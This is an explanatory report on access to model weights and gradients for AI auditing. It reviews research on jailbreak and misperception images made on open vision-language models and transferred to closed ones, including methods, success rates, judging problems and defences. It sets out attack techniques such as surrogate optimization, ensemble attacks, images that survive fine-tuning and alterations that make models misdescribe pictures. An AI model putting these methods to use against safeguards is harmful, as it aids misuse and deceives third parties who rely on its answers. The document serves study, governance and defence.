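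## The case for giving gradients to some people and not others

A third view is that developers have more options than the two considered so far, publishing the weights or keeping them. They could grant different people separate permissions, such as sending queries, fine-tuning, computing gradients and copying the weights. A developer could then give gradients to those who test and repair a model without giving them to everyone.

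Restricting gradients also means withholding the weights from the public, at least for a time. People who wanted to run the model privately or adapt it lose that chance, even if they would never have attacked anything.

### Structured access and the six levels of release

Shevlane (2022) observes in *Structured Access* that a model's weights are both information and a tool. Developers can therefore share the information, or they can keep it and let people use the tool in limited ways, as structured access does. Its controls have to prevent harmful use and stop users from bypassing those controls by altering the model or building a copy.

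Shevlane doubted that developers could get the same result by publishing some of the information and holding back the rest. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model without the code that produced text from it. Users either couldn't generate text or found replacement code online and had the full chatbot. Publishing weights without the code for computing gradients would fail the same way, because backpropagation is a standard algorithm.

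An interface can still allow quite deep access. Shevlane suggested that developers could vet and carry out users' fine-tuning requests, or run an outside researcher's analysis program on the model and send back the results. Such a program could compute gradients, but Shevlane did not discuss gradient access as a separate permission.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels. "Gradient" in the title means a spectrum from closed to open, not a derivative. The paper doesn't treat gradients separately either, but the last column of the table follows from what each level provides.

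| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Can they compute gradients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few chosen outputs | DeepMind's Gopher | No |
| Gradual or staged | More over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | Once they have weights |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney | No |
| Cloud or API | Automated queries, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Only if the developer adds the function |
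| Downloadable | The model, to run and alter | Meta's OPT-175B | Yes |
| Fully open | The training data and code as well | BLOOM | Yes |

A developer can also restrict any of the middle levels of access to approved users. Solaiman warned that this is unreliable for downloadable models because researchers share copies with one another. Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. If a developer gives selected testers the weights so that they can compute gradients, the weights may therefore become available to everyone.

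*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists 19 forms of access, from basic queries to information about the training data. One of them is gradients, which the paper defines as gradients with respect to the weights. But someone testing a model against altered images needs the gradient with respect to the image, which an interface could offer separately.

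Such an interface could leak the model's weights. In the linear example, the gradient with respect to the image is the list of weights, so a single request would reveal all of them. A large network's weights are harder to recover, but Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of internal values may let a user reconstruct them. A developer can also cancel a tester's access but cannot stop images the tester has already optimized from spreading, because they are ordinary files that will work for anyone who obtains them.

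### Procedures for deciding who gets what

An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on what it will test and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) objected that these frameworks gave no procedure for deciding who should have which kind of access. OpenAI's, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for deciding who was trusted. Kembery and Reed wanted companies to evaluate a model under each form of access, assess each group of users, and commit in advance to the conditions for widening or withdrawing access.

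Their template is a grid. Its rows are governments, trusted auditors, the research community and the public, and its columns are a chat interface, a query interface, a fine-tuning interface and downloadable weights. It has no column for gradients, so a company using it unchanged could give a trusted auditor gradients only by handing over the weights.

In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024), Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson found little empirical evidence about the risks and benefits of different forms of access. They asked evaluators to measure, among other things, how each form affects a model's resistance to jailbreaks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists how different forms of access affect misuse as an unanswered question.

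More recently, Toh and Jain (2026) proposed in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that regulators make these decisions instead of developers. They divide systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, based on a system's capability, its autonomy, the stakes in its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. Weights would be open in the lowest tier and unavailable for download in the highest. Auditors would get structured access in the upper two.

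This design addresses the danger that a powerful model will help its own users do harm, but it does little to stop attackers from using one model as a surrogate to develop attacks on another. Small open models like the surrogates Zou and colleagues used could easily fall in the lowest tier, where anyone may compute their gradients. To address this risk, regulators would also need to measure how well attacks built on a model work against others.

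### What testers can do with gradients

Casper and colleagues matched testing techniques to the access they require. Test sets, handwritten attacks, attacks transferred from other models and searches without gradients need only queries. Gradient-based attacks need more than queries, as do hybrid attacks, in which a gradient search starts from an input found some other way. For both kinds, they recommend what they call de facto white-box access, where an auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights.

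The linear example shows what a tester without gradients could miss. If the tester tried 10,000 random patterns of small changes and saw no failures, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 random patterns would cause one. But they would have learned almost nothing about the pattern an attacker with gradients would choose.

Few testers would rely on noise, though. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods compete with gradient attacks on language models, and that people write some of the most effective attacks by hand. Their case for gradients is stronger for images, where gradient attacks dominate. They also point out that black-box methods often produce readable sentences, while gradient searches find strings that look like gibberish and that a person would be very unlikely to try.

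The paper surveys techniques and does not compare what two groups of auditors find when given different access to the same model. For that kind of evidence, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Che and colleagues as showing that access to a model's internal state gives more robust results than queries alone. "Internal state" includes activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input, so this doesn't isolate the value of gradients.

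Bucknall and Trager asked instead what researchers use, reviewing 66 AI safety papers and interviewing 12 researchers. Query access was enough for many capability evaluations, preferably with fine-tuning. Researchers who study the inner workings of models wanted far more access but relied mainly on activations. Gradients mattered most in work on robustness, which includes resistance to attacks. Only seven of the 66 papers were on robustness, so this is thin evidence about the group whose work is most relevant to altered images.

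Bucknall and Trager recommended a research interface with output probabilities, fine-tuning, and continued access to older versions. They left out access to model internals, which they considered too sensitive while the methods that use them were still immature. Robustness researchers would still lack the exact gradients they need, since output probabilities only let them estimate a gradient.

There is also a case for allowing only queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when anything stronger is necessary. Queries avoid some of the risks of deeper access, and their results match how the system would behave in practice. An attack that feeds values directly into a model's internal layers may have no equivalent that a real user could send. This objection is weaker for gradients with respect to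 an image, because a search that uses them produces an image anyone can upload.

On balance, the evidence supports giving gradients to people who test resistance to attacks, but gives much less reason to require them for every audit. The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no authors in common. Bucknall co-wrote both Casper's paper and the one with Kembery and Simpson, and Casper co-wrote Charnock's.

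### Developers choosing their own critics

Defenders of full openness object to the vetting. In February 2024, the software foundation Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 40 people who work on openness in AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) drew on that meeting to list the benefits of openness, including wide scrutiny for security defects, tools for independent researchers and regulators, and uses that nobody had imagined. An approval process tends to lose those unimagined uses, because applicants have to say in advance what they expect to find.

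Bucknall and Trager's figures suggest that academics would lose most. Of the 37 papers from industry labs, 26 relied on models built by the researchers or their employer. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used open models and five used a company's interface. Seven of the 12 interviewees, all of them academics, said that model availability often decided which projects they could pursue. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) favours structured access for academics and raises the question of how to keep such programmes from entrenching inequalities among researchers.

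The other half of the objection is that a company can choose testers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Casper and colleagues think developers have strong incentives to limit outside access unless the law requires it. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of an expert meeting, describes current arrangements as fragmented and largely dependent on private companies. Research on transfer might have suffered if developers had chosen who received gradients. Both Meade and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues built their attacks on open models, so they didn't need a developer's permission. A company would have little reason to approve a project that used its model to break a rival's.

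Shevlane answers the charge of centralizing power by arguing that open release doesn't really distribute power. It lets each user do as they like with the model but gives them no say over what others do with it. Giving people that say requires rules about access, which governments or independent bodies could set. This argument is persuasive for users in general but less so for critics, who need the freedom to look for flaws more than they need a say in everyone else's access.

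Having someone other than the developer make the decision would help more. Bucknall and Trager suggest a board independent of the company's own research, or a separate organization that acts as an intermediary between developers and researchers. They concede that someone would still have to decide what counts as research and who deserves trust. A board could fund or admit newcomers, but it couldn't admit people who don't yet know they have something to find.

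Still, the loss to research and the gain to attackers both depend on what is already public. If older open models are good enough surrogates for attackers, they should also be good enough for much of the research on attacks, so opponents of restriction can't easily argue that one more release adds nothing for attackers but a great deal for researchers. The loss and the gain could differ where a behaviour appears only in the most capable models, as several of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said of the abilities they wanted to study.

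### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

A developer always has its own model's gradients, so publishing them gives its staff no new technique. The release decision determines which outsiders have them. If the developer offers only queries, outside testers and attackers must both work from surrogate models. If it gives gradients to selected testers, they can search the model directly, while attackers still depend on attacks transferring from surrogates. Publishing the weights removes the testers' advantage but brings in many more people who may look for flaws and report them.

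More reports help only if someone can act on them, and Zingg and colleagues think the comparison with open-source software fails here. Most software fixes change a few lines of code and reach users through app stores or automatic updates. In a language model, no particular line is responsible for a flaw. A developer can fine-tune the model against the bad behaviour or try unlearning, which aims to remove specific knowledge. But the researchers cite studies in which such methods proved unreliable and sometimes only hid the flaw better. They conclude that only retraining the model from scratch is certain to remove a flaw, and that this costs too much to do after each discovery. Even the retrained model could produce unsafe answers, because it composes outputs that were never in its training data.

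Repairs are also hard to get to users, because downloaded models have no established update channel. A company may run its copy offline and never hear of the new version, or may have fine-tuned the old one so heavily that an update would break its product. The problem could be worse for vision-language models, since many systems may share one encoder. If the encoder's developer changed its outputs to fix a flaw, each system might need a retrained connector.

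How much a repair helps depends on who is at risk. Suppose 80 percent of the companies using a model install a repaired version. If every company's product has the same number of users, 80 percent of all users gain protection. But the update does nothing to stop people who keep the old version and misuse it.

Closed models are easier to defend because their developers can filter inputs and outputs on their own servers, and every user gets the change at once. Flaws in the weights are just as hard to remove as in open models. Zingg and colleagues' judgment that attackers gain more than defenders is therefore most convincing for misuse of the open model itself. For attacks that transfer to closed models, whether the judgment holds depends on how quickly developers can block them.

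### Hardening a model before release

Adversarial training tries to make a model resist attacks by including them in its training. For altered images, the aim is to find weights w that make the following quantity small on average over the training images x:

max L(w, x + d), over all changes d in which no value moves by more than e

L is again the loss, here for the answer the developer wants. At each training step, the defender uses the gradient with respect to the image to find a change d that makes the loss as large as possible, then uses the gradient with respect to the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. The defender thus runs the attacker's search as part of training.

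A search of k steps requires k + 1 gradient computations for each update of the weights instead of one, so a ten-step search makes training take about 11 times as much computation. With the 5,000 steps that Qi and colleagues used for a jailbreak image, it would take about 5,000 times as much. In practice, trainers have to use much shorter searches than a patient attacker can run. The method also covers only changes up to the limit e, while a jailbreak image need not resemble any ordinary photograph. Casper and colleagues add that training on problematic examples can leave the underlying weakness in place and may create new ones.

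Adversarial training is most useful to companies that build products on the released model, because outsiders can't tamper with a company's copy. Someone misusing their own copy can fine-tune the added resistance away.

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data holds up better against fine-tuning. Zingg and colleagues describe it as one of the few safeguards that stay robust after a developer publishes the weights. They also cite evidence that there is a limit to how far fine-tuning can raise a model's abilities beyond what its original training provides. If testers find a dangerous ability before release, the developer can still remove the relevant data and train again, or decide not to publish. However, filtering does not make a model less useful as a surrogate, since a vision encoder can help people build attacks without containing any dangerous knowledge.

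Testers need time as well as gradients. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic hosts that model, so it could keep changing the safeguards afterwards. A developer that publishes weights has to find the serious flaws before release, while the people who download the model can look for them indefinitely.

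## Do jailbreak images made on open models work on closed ones?

The case against release relies on attacks transferring from open models to closed ones. The best-known evidence for this comes from the text attacks of 2023. The evidence for images is weaker, since most jailbreak images made on one open vision-language model fail on others. A newer method has produced an image that works on other open models and, less often, on small closed ones. In tests on large closed models that compared this method with sending the request alone, it had almost no advantage.

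### Failures across 40 open models

Schaeffer and colleagues (ICLR 2025) assembled more than 40 open models with different vision encoders, language models and training data. They built 18 of these themselves. They optimized images against 30 of the models, one at a time, and tested the images on others.

The attack always succeeded on the model whose gradients it used, in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. The image did little or nothing on any other model, even if the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model.

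Optimizing on several models at once had helped with text jailbreaks, so the researchers tried it with images on three groups of eight models. A single image jailbroke all eight models in its group but failed on every model outside it.

Finding one image that jailbroke eight models took about as many steps as finding one for a single model. This led the researchers to suggest that the images may fail to transfer because an image can vary in far more ways than a short text suffix. The search may therefore find an image that works on each model separately without exploiting a weakness they share. That freedom to vary can't fully explain the failure, because altered images do transfer between image classifiers, although those attacks usually limit how much each pixel can change.

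The researchers stressed that they had not ruled out transferable image jailbreaks, and that limited computing power had kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks. They also tested no closed models. A jailbreak image that doesn't work on a second open model with the same encoder seems unlikely to work on a closed model of unknown design, but that is an inference.

### Close relatives and fine-tuned copies

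The exceptions were models nearly identical to one another. Four models had started with the same encoder, language model and untrained connector, and their training data overlapped. An image optimized on one of them raised the harm score of the other three from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The score of the model it was optimized on reached about 87.5 percent.

These scores are average ratings, not shares of requests. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to percentages. A score of 15 percent means an average rating of 1.6, and 87.5 percent means 4.5.

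Transfer weakened as a model was trained further. When an image was made on a model after one pass through its training data and tested on the same model after three passes, it raised the score only from about 30 to about 40 percent. Images did not transfer at all to a variant whose connector had a separate first stage of training. When the researchers attacked eight closely related models together, the resulting image raised the score on a ninth nearly to the maximum, but this attack also failed on the variant with the extra stage.

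An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a company's closed model, but may well have the open model that the company built it from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*. They fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-VL on examples meant to make it safer, then tried images made on the original model against the fine-tuned versions. Ordinary optimized images succeeded 24 to 71 percent of the time when fine-tuning left the vision encoder unchanged, and never when it changed the encoder. Images designed to survive fine-tuning succeeded 87 to 99 percent of the time in either case.

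That range comes from keyword matching, which checks for a wanted opening phrase and the absence of refusal words, not whether the answers were useful to a criminal. The attack also changed the wording of the request, but the new wording alone succeeded less than 9 percent of the time on the fine-tuned models. In a separate test without the added wording, the image raised the share of text continuations rated toxic from 15 to 58 percent by one automated measure and from 5 to 49 percent by another.

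The attack worked much less well on models that weren't derived from the one it targeted. Wang and colleagues report that their images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the targeted model.

### Why text transfers better than images

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed a reason for the difference. Suppose two models give the same answer to every input, but the internal numbers of one are a rotated version of the other's. Any change to the input affects both models equally, because they compute the same function. A change made directly to the internal numbers of the first model usually doesn't work on the second, where the harmful direction is different. The share of the effect that carries over is

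R = cos θ

where θ is the angle between the harmful direction and its rotated version. If the rotation is random and there are H internal numbers, R averages zero and its typical size is 1/√H. With H = 4,096, as in many language models of about 7 billion weights, that is 1.6 percent. The chance of keeping even a tenth of the effect is less than 3 in a billion. In the linear example, a square root of this kind gave the attacker a large advantage over random noise, and here it works against them.

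Gupta and colleagues say this argument does not predict that image attacks transfer, even though an image is an input, because the language model never processes the image itself. It processes the numbers its connector produces from the image, and each model's connector produces them differently. For the language model, an altered image is more like interference with its internal numbers than like a new sentence.

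Several experiments support this. Gupta and colleagues took 16 models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used and optimized text suffixes on two at a time. The suffixes succeeded on the other 14 at rates from 0 to 100 percent, whereas jailbreak images had almost always failed to transfer. No two of the models they compared represented the same images similarly just after the connector. When they bypassed the encoder and connector and directly optimized the numbers entering the language model, the attack transferred.

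The theory also fits the results on closely related models. Among 13 fine-tuned versions of one language model, internal representations had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and attacks on those representations transferred well. Transfer mostly failed between independently developed models, whose similarities were below 0.05. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation and that the similarity measures they used may not be enough to predict transfer. They also say models may become more alike internally as they grow, which would make such attacks transfer better.

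Their experiments covered only models with connectors. Early-fusion models turn images into tokens and process them together with words, so one might expect jailbreak images to transfer between these models as text does. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, tested this on Chameleon, a family of early-fusion models from Meta. Their best image got the 7-billion-weight version to comply with 72.5 percent of 80 harmful requests that they had not used to optimize the image.

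The images never succeeded on the 30-billion-parameter Chameleon. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a connector, they raised the success rate from 8.8 to 10.0 percent, or one more request out of 80. The best text suffix reached 41.3 percent on LLaVA, but another did slightly worse than no attack.

This replication is useful because a separate group ran it on a different kind of model, but the method may explain part of the failure. Turning a picture into tokens involves a step with no usable gradient, so the researchers had to approximate it. In a related test, the success rate of one type of image fell from 70 percent to zero when the same model processed it normally. Images that stop working under such a small change would have had trouble transferring to any other model.

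Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, found similar fragility in a model with a connector, where a tiny change to the surrogate's own weights could make a successful image fail. They concluded that the search tends to exploit fine detail and early processing steps peculiar to one model, and that nothing in the search discourages this as long as the image works on the surrogate.

### An image that does transfer

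In February 2026, Cui, Li and colleagues reported in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that jailbreak images made on a single surrogate model can work on other models. Their method, UltraBreak, discourages the search for an image from relying on the surrogate's peculiarities. They made one image on the 7-billion-weight Qwen2-VL and used it for every request in a test.

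The table gives average success rates in percent. UMK is an older attack that optimizes an image and a piece of text together. The hand-made images show the request as printed text, so each request needs its own image.

| Targets and test | Request alone | UMK | Hand-made images | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five other open models, SafeBench | 40.57 | 20.00 | 66.54 | 71.05 |
| Five other open models, AdvBench | 5.96 | 5.19 | Not tested | 52.19 |
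| Five other open models, MM-SafetyBench | 35.10 | 21.82 | Not tested | 58.50 |
| Three small closed models | 20.00 | 14.59 | Not tested | 32.26 |
| GPT-5 | 24.00 | 24.00 | Not tested | 26.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.00 | 16.00 | Not tested | 20.00 |

UltraBreak succeeded on 71 percent of SafeBench requests, but the five target models complied with more than half that many without any attack. One of them, a version of LLaVA-1.6, complied with 80 percent. High baselines don't explain the AdvBench result, however, because the same models complied with only 6 percent of those requests without the attack. Their AdvBench answers also scored higher under attack than without it on StrongREJECT, a second automated scorer that rates how specific and convincing an answer is.

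Some of the gain came from text, since UltraBreak rewords the request as well as adding an image. Cui and colleagues measured the two effects separately on four of the five open models. On AdvBench, plain requests succeeded about 6 percent of the time and reworded requests without an image 25 percent. Adding an image optimized without UltraBreak's restrictions, which keep the search from overfitting to the surrogate, raised the rate only to 30 percent. The full method reached 58 percent, so its image added about 32 percentage points to the effect of the rewording.

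This comparison largely reconciles the study with the one by Schaeffer and colleagues. An ordinary optimized image raised the success rate only about 4 points above what the wording alone achieved. UMK succeeded on 98 percent of SafeBench requests on the model it was made on, but on the other open models its average success rate was half the rate with no attack. Cui and colleagues therefore reproduced the earlier failure with ordinary methods before reporting success with a different one, and Schaeffer and colleagues had explicitly left open the possibility that a better search might find images that transfer.

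The two sets of targets also differed. Two of Cui's five open targets, Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen2.5-VL, come from the same developer as the surrogate. On SafeBench, UltraBreak raised the average for these two by 48 points and for the other three by 19, although LLaVA's high starting point left little room for improvement. Cui and colleagues note that the Qwen models came from distinct training pipelines, so they aren't closely related in the sense used in the earlier experiments. The gap was smaller on AdvBench, where the average rose by 53 points for the Qwen models and 42 for the others, so similarity between models from the same developer can't explain most of the transfer.

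### The comparison with hand-made images

UltraBreak beats hand-made images by 4.5 points on SafeBench, but only because of one model, LLaVA. On LLaVA, UltraBreak scored 88 percent, while the hand-made images scored 48 percent, well below the 80 percent for plain requests. UltraBreak's wording alone scored 92 percent on LLaVA, so the optimized image added nothing. Without LLaVA, the hand-made images lead by 71 percent to 67.

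An attacker who can make a new image for each request would therefore have gained little from gradients in this test. UltraBreak's practical advantage is that one image can be reused for many requests.

As Cui and colleagues restricted the search, shapes like letters appeared in the optimized image, so it also came to resemble the hand-made ones. They think these shapes transfer because vision-language models learn to read text in pictures, whatever encoder or connector they have. If so, UltraBreak gets around the obstacle that Gupta and colleagues described, because it uses shapes that different models have all learned to recognize. This is closer to writing a message to the model than to exploiting quirks of its internal numbers, and people can write such messages without gradients.

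Cui and colleagues found that the shapes and the better transfer appeared together, but they didn't prove that the shapes caused it. The shapes might be a side effect of whatever makes the image work. Testing this would require comparing equally robust images with and without the shapes.

### Closed models

UltraBreak raised the attack success rate by 13 percentage points on GPT-4.1-nano, 14 on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 10 on Claude 3 Haiku. The percentages are consistent with about 50 requests per model, so each gain amounts to five to seven extra successes. Taken together, the gains are probably not due to chance. But all three models were smaller and cheaper than their developers' best, and Claude 3 Haiku dated from 2024.

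Cui and colleagues also left the most harmful requests out of this test, for ethical reasons and to avoid being blocked by the companies. The models may have been less firmly trained to refuse the remaining requests, which would help explain why one in five succeeded with no attack. The results can't show whether the image would have helped with requests for the kind of information that worries governments most.

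On GPT-5 the gain was 2 percentage points, which would be one request if the test used 50. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate fell by 10 points. Cui and colleagues attribute these poor results to model size. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and declined with a larger target, and these two targets are far larger than a 7-billion-parameter surrogate. They expect larger surrogates to do better but lacked the computing power to test this.

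Lin and colleagues gave the attacker more chances: they generated up to 100 different images for each request on an open 7-billion-weight model and counted a success if any of them worked. The table shows the range of results over three sets of requests, for ordinary optimized images and for their improved ones.

| Closed target | Ordinary images, percent | Improved images, percent |
|---|---|---|
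| GPT-5 | 0–1 | 1–3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1–3 | 1–5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4–16 | 6–19 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 70 percent on closed models. That average includes a rise on GPT-5 from one success to two in 100 requests. With one image per request, the improved method succeeded on 2 percent of requests to GPT-5, 3 percent to Gemini 2.5 Pro and none to Claude Sonnet 4.

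Lin and colleagues found much higher rates on open models with connectors, but the baseline may explain much of the apparent conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues. Lin and colleagues' improved images succeeded on 44 percent of AdvBench requests to LLaVA-1.6. Cui and colleagues found that the same model complied with 21 percent of them after a single try with no attack. Allowing up to 100 tries might account for much of the difference even if the images had no particular effect.

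The results for GPT-5 show how much the choice of requests and the scoring matter. Cui and colleagues recorded 24 percent success without any attack, while Lin and colleagues recorded at most 3 percent after up to 100 attacks. Neither figure on its own measures how safe GPT-5 is. The difference an image makes within one study is more useful, and it was about 2 points in both. Lin and colleagues' difference is measured against ordinary optimized images, because their main results don't include plain requests.

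Two papers report more success. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) gives average success rates of 17.0 percent on GPT-4o, 29.6 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro for images made on an open Qwen model. These targets are older, and the results vary widely with the set of requests, from 11 to 59 percent on Gemini. The table compares the attack with another attack but not with plain requests, so it's unclear how many requests would have succeeded without one. In October, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reported that images made on an open model can get past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest closed target in any of these studies. That is a reason not to treat the failures on GPT-5 as permanent, though one method working on one model doesn't establish how often transfer happens.

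### Judging what counts as a jailbreak

Schaeffer and colleagues had already found the baseline problem in earlier research. Niu and colleagues claimed in 2024 that their jailbreak images transferred between open models. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and did not report how often unattacked models refused. Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the paper's examples, a request for a fake news article, to the target model without an image and got nearly the same answer. They also found that randomness in the models' answers alone could shift success rates by 10 percentage points in either direction.

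Automated judges are another source of error. Cui and colleagues used a classifier from HarmBench, and Lin and colleagues combined it with a check for refusal phrases. Schaeffer and colleagues had also tried the classifier, but it frequently disagreed with their own judgments, and they left its scores out of their results. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) used a different judge, which agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time, or 0.594 after correcting for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. The researchers found no pattern in the errors that would change their conclusions. A judge of this quality can still detect a rise from 6 to 52 percent, but it is poorly suited to distinguishing 26 percent from 24.

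### Defences

Rando and colleagues tested a defence called Circuit Breakers, which trains a model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing. Although the training used only text, new jailbreak images optimized against the defended model succeeded at most 10 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent without the defence. This was a harder test than transfer, because the attacker had the defended model's gradients. The result suggests that a closed provider might protect a model against jailbreak images without anticipating each one. In this test, however, the defended model often produced gibberish.

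Filters that look for improbable text were less promising. Optimized suffixes stood out because they are unlikely strings, but jailbreak images scored as more probable than harmless images on the same measure.

Wang and colleagues tested safety fine-tuning as a defence against transferred images. It worked against attacks that altered wording, cutting their success rate on the smaller Qwen2-VL from 90 percent to under 9, but it didn't stop the images designed to survive fine-tuning. A company that builds on an open model therefore can't assume that training it to refuse written attacks will protect it against images made on the original model.

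Lin and colleagues note that commercial models come with additional safety filters. The low success rates on GPT-5 and Claude therefore measure the model and its filters together, and we can't tell from them how much of the resistance comes from the model itself.

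## Can altered images make closed models misread what they see?

Closed models have mostly resisted jailbreak images, but they often misread altered pictures. In a test published in September 2026, closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI described the wrong scene about four times in five when shown pictures that had been altered using only open encoders.

### How the goal differs from a jailbreak

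A jailbreak has to overcome a model's training to refuse, but a misperception attack usually doesn't. If an attacker alters a photograph of a poisonous mushroom so that a model perceives an edible one, the model can give a helpful and truthful answer about the edible mushroom. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that training a model to refuse harmful requests does nothing to prevent this.

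To find the limits of such attacks, they imagine a perfect one, in which people see one picture and the model receives another chosen by the attacker. A real altered image can't achieve more than this swap. The swap could make a model call one person by another's name. But if a user asked a model with access to current news "who died today?", no picture could make it honestly name someone who is still alive.

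The attack is therefore of little use to someone who only wants an answer for themselves, since they could upload the other picture. It is useful when somebody else looks at the original picture and relies on the model's answer, or when a filter must approve a picture that other people will see. The person harmed is usually a third party, such as a social media user who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine.

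### A test on 24 models

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested O-Attack on 1,000 pairs of pictures. They slightly altered the first picture in each pair so that three open CLIP encoders would represent it much as they did the second, then showed the altered pictures to 24 vision-language models. They did not query these models while making the pictures, so any success came entirely from transfer.

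To score an attempt, the researchers had the target model describe both the altered picture and the second picture of the pair. A language model then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as a success. The scoring instructions define 0.5 to 0.7 as "same subject but different perspectives or missing details", so a success means roughly that the target model named the attacker's chosen subject, even if it got some details wrong.

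O-Attack succeeded 77.1 percent of the time on ten models that the study classes as commercial and frontier, and 81.7 percent on fourteen other widely used models. Rates for individual models ranged from 49.2 percent on Seed 2.0 to 95.5 percent on LLaVA-1.6. Several of the ten, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, are open-weight, so 77.1 percent isn't an average for closed models alone. The average for four closed models was 81 percent, with rates of 77.2 percent on GPT-5.4, 81.6 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 80.9 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 85.7 on a version of Grok. The Claude and Gemini models tested were not their developers' largest.

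High baselines made several of the jailbreak studies hard to interpret, but this test doesn't have that problem. Two older attacks in the same test succeeded on the ten commercial models only 2.1 and 0.6 percent of the time. Evidently, descriptions of two unrelated pictures rarely match by chance, so nearly all of O-Attack's successes must come from the alterations.

The results depend heavily on how much the attacker is allowed to change the picture. On six of the commercial models, the average success rate was 81.4 percent with the usual limit, 67.3 percent with three-quarters of it and 47.7 percent with half. Halving the limit reduced the rate on GPT-5.4 from 77.2 to 52 percent and on Kimi K2.5 from 79.7 to 25 percent. The individual models' rates at the two lower limits are all whole percentages, which suggests that they were measured on about 100 pairs per model instead of 1,000.

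The percentages also overstate how convincing some successes were, because the answers kept traces of the original picture. When the researchers altered a picture of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water, several models described geese or ducks beside a brightly coloured dock. An altered picture of a motorboat was described as sheep looking out of a red vehicle, and Qwen 3.5 called that scene surreal and digitally manipulated. Someone comparing such an answer with the picture would know something was wrong.

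The alterations affected answers to questions as well as descriptions. Using a separate set of pictures, the researchers asked six models specific questions about what each original showed. Average accuracy fell from 60.7 percent on the unaltered pictures to 16.1 percent on the altered ones.

Letting models reason for longer before answering did not reliably protect them. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 70 percent of the time with high reasoning effort and 64 percent with no reasoning. The six-point difference might be chance, but a good defence would have produced a large drop. Li, Zhao and colleagues found the same with earlier models in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). They suggested that models reason only in text, after their vision components have already misread the picture.

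### Why these images transfer

Jailbreak images made on one open model rarely work on another, but the transfer rates here are high. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to features of perception that different models share. Models trained separately still have to recognise geese, boats and faces, so an alteration that resembles geese to one encoder may resemble geese to another.

Nie and colleagues looked for such common ground by comparing two CLIP encoders with the encoders of two open vision-language models. They measured whether the encoders treated the same pictures as alike, and found similarities across several of the later layers. The measure doesn't change if one encoder's internal numbers are rotated, so two encoders can respond to the same shapes in a picture, and score as similar, even if they store "geese" as quite different lists of numbers. The finding is therefore compatible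 with the argument by Gupta and colleagues that interference with one model's internal numbers usually fails on another.

The alterations themselves support the same conclusion. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's changes, they saw coherent outlines of objects from the second picture. Zhang and colleagues also noticed faint visible features in their own altered images and suggested that these might partly explain the transfer. The attack seems to work partly by drawing a faint version of one picture over another.

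A search for a jailbreak has fewer ordinary pictures to draw on. There are countless pictures of geese, but no ordinary picture, apart from printed text, means "comply with the next request". This would also explain why UltraBreak, the jailbreak method that transferred best between open models, produced shapes like letters.

None of this guarantees that an altered image will transfer to a particular model. Nie and colleagues say that similar encoders aren't enough to establish transfer, and that results from one version of a model shouldn't be taken as measurements of another.

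### What became of a 2025 attack

Li and colleagues reported that M-Attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. When Nie and colleagues ran it against GPT-5.4, with the same three encoders they used for their own method, it succeeded only 29.1 percent of the time. At first sight, OpenAI seems to have made its models far more robust in little over a year.

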